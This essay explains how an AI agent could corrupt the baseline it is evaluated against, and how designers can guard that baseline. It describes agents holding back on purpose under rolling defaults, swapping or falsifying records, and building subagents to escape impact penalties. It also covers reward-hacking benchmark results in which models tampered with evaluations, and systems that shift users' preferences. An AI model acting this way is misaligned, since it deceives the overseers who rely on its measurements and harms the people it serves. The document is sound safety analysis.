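Designers can set up the comparison so that a worse default puts the agent at a disadvantage. In the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent gets the added reward for a later task only once the simulated idle agent has also finished it, so a slower default would delay the reward.

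### Three questions about any default

Someone who has to approve a default can ask:

1. Can the agent act before someone fixes or measures the default?
2. Does the agent gain if the default is worse?
3. What would it cost the agent to worsen the default, compared with the cost of an honest improvement?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is a clear no, the agent has no incentive to interfere, though it may still do damage by accident. If both answers are yes, the danger depends on how much the agent must give up to interfere.

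*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the first question more precisely. It studies agents that learn what to aim for while they act. In its example, a child will follow whatever career a parent recommends, and becoming a banker earns more reward than becoming a doctor. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals a fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

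They call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the expected result, and *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the world that the agent discovers but doesn't create. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as another of their examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can switch the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each side still has a 50% chance of being the one whose victory is rewarded, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier.

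An agent can use the same trick on a default. Suppose the controller has 16 incidents in wet years and 8 in dry ones, while the agent has 17 and 9 and so fails every year. If the agent swaps the labels on the controller's two records, the default becomes 8 in wet years and 16 in dry ones, and the agent passes every dry year. The average default is still 12, so checking that the agent hasn't changed the average is not enough when the designer uses a pass mark.

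### Inaction: restricting oneself and building helpers

If inaction means a no-op at the present moment, the agent can make its default worse before the comparison. Suppose the old controller would resume dosing if the new agent stopped. A no-op then leads to 12 incidents a year, and an agent with 15 fails. If the agent first disconnects the old controller, which may take a single command, a no-op leads to 40 incidents, and the same agent appears to prevent 25. The agent doesn't have to intend this effect. The car that accelerated toward the red light also made its own no-op dangerous.

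An initial inaction default avoids this problem because it describes a world in which the agent never touched the controller. Distance penalties have another weakness when they measure what the agent is *able* to do. Stuart Armstrong, coauthor of the earlier low-impact proposal, explains it in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

His robot lives in a gridworld and earns a reward for reaching a blue button. A red button stands for power that the designers don't want the robot to gain, so they penalize it for becoming better able to reach the red button than it would have been under the default. Suppose each step of distance reduces this ability by 10%, so that it is 0.9 from one step away and 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, from eight steps away. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so if the penalty is heavy, the robot does better to take a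 long detour.

Now suppose the robot can easily block itself from turning while it walks. It could then no longer reach the red button quickly, even from the next square, so its measured ability to do so doesn't rise and it can take the short route without a penalty. The robot gives up an option it would never have used, only because the penalty counts that option.

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it would accept a loss now to limit what it can choose later. The robot is dynamically inconsistent under the starting-state default and both inaction defaults because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, and the agent can remove some of those actions. Since the problem occurs under all three defaults, it isn't caused by the way stepwise inaction restarts the comparison at every step. For example, an agent penalized for gaining control over water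 pressure might lock a relief valve before taking over the pumps, and then be unable to open the valve in an emergency.

An agent can control the comparison more finely by building a *subagent*, another machine that pursues its goal. Under stepwise inaction, the penalty is zero whenever the agent takes a no-op. So the agent programs the subagent to wait two turns and then do whatever earns the reward. Because of the wait, switching the subagent on doesn't change what the agent itself could achieve, so this step incurs no penalty either. From then on the agent takes only no-ops, which keeps its penalty at zero while the subagent acts without restriction.

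Initial inaction is a more robust default. The robot can still send a helper down the short route, because the penalty counts the robot's distance from the red button and not the helper's. But the robot has to give up some control over the helper, since if it could order the helper to press the button, the helper's position would count toward the robot's own ability to press it. The helper also can't press the button without triggering the penalty. Using a helper therefore weakens the rule from one against being able to press the button to one against pressing it.

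How much a subagent undermines a penalty depends on the penalty's purpose. Attainable utility is supposed to stop an agent from gaining power, and Armstrong concludes that subagents mostly defeat it under initial inaction. A subagent doesn't help the agent get around relative reachability, which is supposed to keep other states within reach, because the agent loses some of its ability to reach them unless it keeps control of the subagent.

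Designers could try to count the helper's abilities as well, but they would first have to define "helper". Armstrong imagines the robot pushing a boulder that rolls past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose to, but the behavior of a helper with a fixed program is just as predetermined.

The acceptance rule mostly avoids this problem, because V measures how things turn out for people. If a machine the agent built contaminates the water, V(p) falls by as much as if the agent had contaminated the water directly. The rule works only if the engineers trace the damage to the agent's decision to build the machine, and keep measuring for as long as the machine runs.

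### The deployed policy: holding back and altering records

A candidate can't affect a record that ended before the candidate existed, unless it can edit the stored copy. The risk is greater with a rolling default, where today's policy becomes the default for tomorrow's. If the same agent expects to be judged against that default, it gains by performing badly now.

How much an agent gains by worsening its default depends on the reward rule. Suppose an agent could keep the plant at 4 incidents a year, and the company awards one point for each incident fewer than in the previous year. The plant starts at 12 incidents a year. An agent that keeps it at 4 earns 8 points in the first year and none afterwards, with 16 incidents over four years. An agent that alternates between 4 and 12 earns 8 points every second year, for a total of 16 points and 32 incidents over the same period.

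Deducting a point for every additional incident solves this. The total score then equals the first default minus the last count, whatever happens in between, so the alternating agent ends with zero.

A pass mark gives the agent a different reason to hold back. Suppose the company keeps the agent only if incidents fall by at least one every year. An agent that cuts incidents straight to 4 a year passes once and then fails, because it can't reach 3. An agent that lowers the yearly count by one each time passes for eight years. The plant has 60 incidents in that time, compared with 32 if the agent had done its best throughout.

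Altering the record can take much less effort than holding back. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models as agents on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one example, which Thaman reconstructed from recurring patterns rather than a single run, the agent had to make a program four times as fast. It reported a 5.1-fold speedup, but the program had hardly improved. Changes to the comparison, including a false addition to the original program's running time, accounted for 4.7 of the 5.1.

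The share of runs in which a model took any illegitimate shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. About a fifth of these shortcuts involved tampering with the evaluation, so the rate of altering the comparison is lower. Newer models may behave differently.

The results suggest that models exploit shortcuts more often when honest solutions are harder by comparison. Thaman made the honest solutions harder while leaving the shortcuts the same. The typical successful honest run went from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models, to as much as 22.3%. The two Claude models went from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be chance. So an agent that leaves its default alone on easy tasks may worsen or redefine it when a real improvement is difficult.

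### Chemical plants that made more waste

People in carbon markets have worsened a default for money. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying it. The credits covered the difference between what a plant released and what it would have released without the project, and buyers could use them in place of cutting their own emissions.

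In an invented example, a plant makes 100 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, destroys all of it and receives credits for 100 tonnes. If it makes and destroys 150 tonnes instead, it receives credits for 150. It releases nothing in either case, but the extra production makes the default 50 tonnes worse. Buyers can use the extra credits to emit more, even though the plant's emissions haven't fallen.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it than in periods when they could. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they produced. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reports that two plants lowered their waste rate while ineligible for credits and raised it again afterwards. A third stopped making the refrigerant until it could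 earn credits again. At many plants, production exactly matched the amount eligible for credits. This suggests that the eligibility limits capped production, but also that plants produced right up to the cap.

Russian plants took part in a separate scheme. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste gases at two of them rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Schneider explains that destroying one tonne of gas earned thousands of credits because these gases warm the climate strongly.

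The plants fail on all three questions. They could change their output before anyone measured it, they earned more when the default was worse, and making extra waste cost little compared with the credits. Each plant's behavior when credits stopped is strong evidence that the payments caused the increase. The effect on total emissions is harder to judge, because other CDM rules were strict enough to leave some real reductions without credit. The managers were people who understood the scheme, so we can't infer from this case how often an AI agent would do the same. The case does show that accurate measurement isn't enough, since a meter that correctly recorded the 150 tonnes would have helped the plant claim its credits.

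### Human behavior: dependence, reports and preferences

An agent can weaken a human default without deceiving anyone. Suppose it handles every difficult day at the water plant, and the operators' unaided count rises from 9 to 11 because they are out of practice. Candidate B, with 10, failed against the old figure and now passes, although it hasn't improved. The agent gives up nothing by doing this, because its owners usually want it to do more of the work.

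When the default is an estimate of what one person would achieve, an agent can also influence it through her reports. Under Kosoy's timeline method, for example, an agent could persuade the user that she would manage badly alone. If an operator who would have 9 incidents alone comes to believe that she would have 14, an agent that has 12 will seem helpful to her.

An agent may also change what people want, and so change V itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can expose him to conspiracy theories. The first exposure, which Bob rates at −100, turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three exposures total +100, and each further one adds another 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will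 therefore convert him, and the converted Bob would judge that leaving him alone was a poor default.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans can remove this incentive, since a single exposure scores −100, but it can create others. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait brings immediate reward but reduces users' trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

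Judging everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers record his preferences, the system will work to keep him that way. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will say he wants to stay as he is. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his original wish encourages him to become one and then holds him to it, although the changed Derek dislikes every step.

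A third option is to use the preferences that the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This makes inaction the default for the person's preferences as well as for the outcome. It allows people to change, but it gives the AI no credit for helping someone toward better judgment, as a teacher or therapist might. It can also lead the AI to push Derek into poetry, as before.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, *unambiguous desirability*:

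**accept policy p if V_θ(p) ≥ V_θ(inaction) for every θ**

Here θ is any set of preferences that the person could come to have, and V_θ is the value as judged by those preferences. This is the acceptance rule with a margin of zero, applied once for each θ. An agent can't pass by changing the person's preferences, because the original ones still count.

The rule may permit only inaction. Bob's two selves want opposite things, so any policy that one prefers to inaction is worse than inaction for the other. An agent that can persuade people of more things also has to satisfy more possible selves, including some that nobody would want to become. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system. That advice works better for a recommendation system than for an agent whose inaction would leave a city's water untreated.

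### Fixing the default and guarding the measurement

The simplest protection is to fix the default before the agent can influence it. Engineers can measure the controller's incidents before they introduce the agent, store the result, and never base the agent's reward on its own past performance. Similarly, a carbon scheme can use a common benchmark instead of each plant's history. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23, under which a plant gets no credit for destroying waste beyond the amount the benchmark allows.

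The drawback of freezing the default is that it goes out of date. How much this matters seems to vary. Some of the methods in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keep a new policy close to a fixed reference policy. The researchers worried that this would limit performance, so they also tried replacing the reference after every round. They found no substantial improvement, whereas resetting the reference brought large gains on some language tasks. But when human preferences form part of the default, freezing them can hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown.

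Even when the default is fixed, the agent must not be able to tamper with how its performance is measured. In Thaman's experiments, a set of safeguards that included keeping the grading out of the agents' reach cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference small enough to be chance. The safeguards had to be combined to get this result, since none cut exploits by more than about 42% on its own. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models learn to find subtler exploits.

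At the water plant, this would mean the agent can't write to the incident log, choose which samples go to the laboratory or see how the engineers calculate the default. These precautions take little effort, so there's little reason to omit them. But they protect only the record, and don't stop an agent from making the operators less capable or disconnecting the fallback.

### Computing the default as if the agent had never acted

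The designer can also estimate what the default would have been without the agent's influence and judge the agent against that estimate. The agent then gains nothing by damaging the real default. Armstrong and colleagues use this kind of calculation to make any learning process uninfluenceable.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a method for parts of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means to its goal, such as people's opinions. In its toy example, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. The agent gets 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for the short way, which is open only if the person is in the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the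 person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path, because the calculation starts from the new situation.

We can treat the default in the same way, by calculating V(d) as if the agent had left the operators and the controller alone. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate this. The best is to simulate a trusted policy in place of the agent. If that is impossible, the designer can assume a natural trend or hold the sensitive quantity at its present value. All three remove the incentive, but they can be wrong about what would have happened. Beyond a single step, the designer can't learn the necessary effects from experiments alone and needs a good simulator or further assumptions.

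Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in the topics it shows them. All three versions of the method slowed the change in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But tastes still changed, even when the system chose topics at random. Similarly, operators can lose their skill even when the agent has nothing to gain from that loss.

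The calculated default does not show this loss. Suppose the engineers correctly estimate that the operators would have 9 incidents if the agent had never arrived, but the operators now have 14 when they work without it. Comparing the agent with the estimate of 9 is fair, but the plant will have 14 incidents if it has to switch the agent off. The engineers therefore also need to test how the operators now perform without the agent, and count any decline against the agent's policy.

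Marklund and colleagues calculate the no-agent value from the date the agent becomes available, so nothing the agent does later can lower it. But if a company treats every annual update as a new agent, the calculation starts again each year from a world that the previous version has already changed, and last year's damage becomes part of this year's default. To avoid this, the company would have to keep the original starting date, but its simulation of the world without the agent would become less reliable each year.

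### Withholding the agent from some cases

A company with many similar cases can measure the default directly by withholding the agent from a random sample of them. Suppose it runs 100 water plants and withholds candidate C from ten of them each year. Those ten use the old controller and have 12 incidents each instead of 4, so the measurement causes 80 extra incidents a year. If incidents happen independently, the estimate of 12 has a standard error of about 1.1. Withholding C from only five plants causes 40 extra incidents but raises the standard error to about 1.5.

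This keeps the default current without a simulator, but the agent must not be able to affect the ten plants. If it runs a plant upstream, it could send them dirtier water. The company can discourage this by choosing the ten plants as late as possible. An agent that doesn't know which plants will be used for comparison has to worsen conditions at all 100 to be sure of affecting those ten, and the damage at the other 90 counts against it.

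Random assignment can fail in less obvious ways. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an older method that moves recommendation systems between groups of users, to make it harder for a system to benefit from tastes it has shaped. Compared with leaving the systems in place, the moves at first reduced changes in users' tastes because the systems learned more slowly. Later the systems became more accurate, and tastes changed more than they would have without the moves.

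Withholding also measures the default as it is now, including any harm the agent has already done. If operators rotate among all 100 plants, they lose practice, which will worsen results at the ten comparison plants. The company can look for this by comparing the sample with an older record or with plants that have never used the agent. If operators have 14 incidents in the sample and 9 at plants that never had the agent, lost skill is one possible reason, but the company would have to check for others, such as differences in the water, before blaming the agent.
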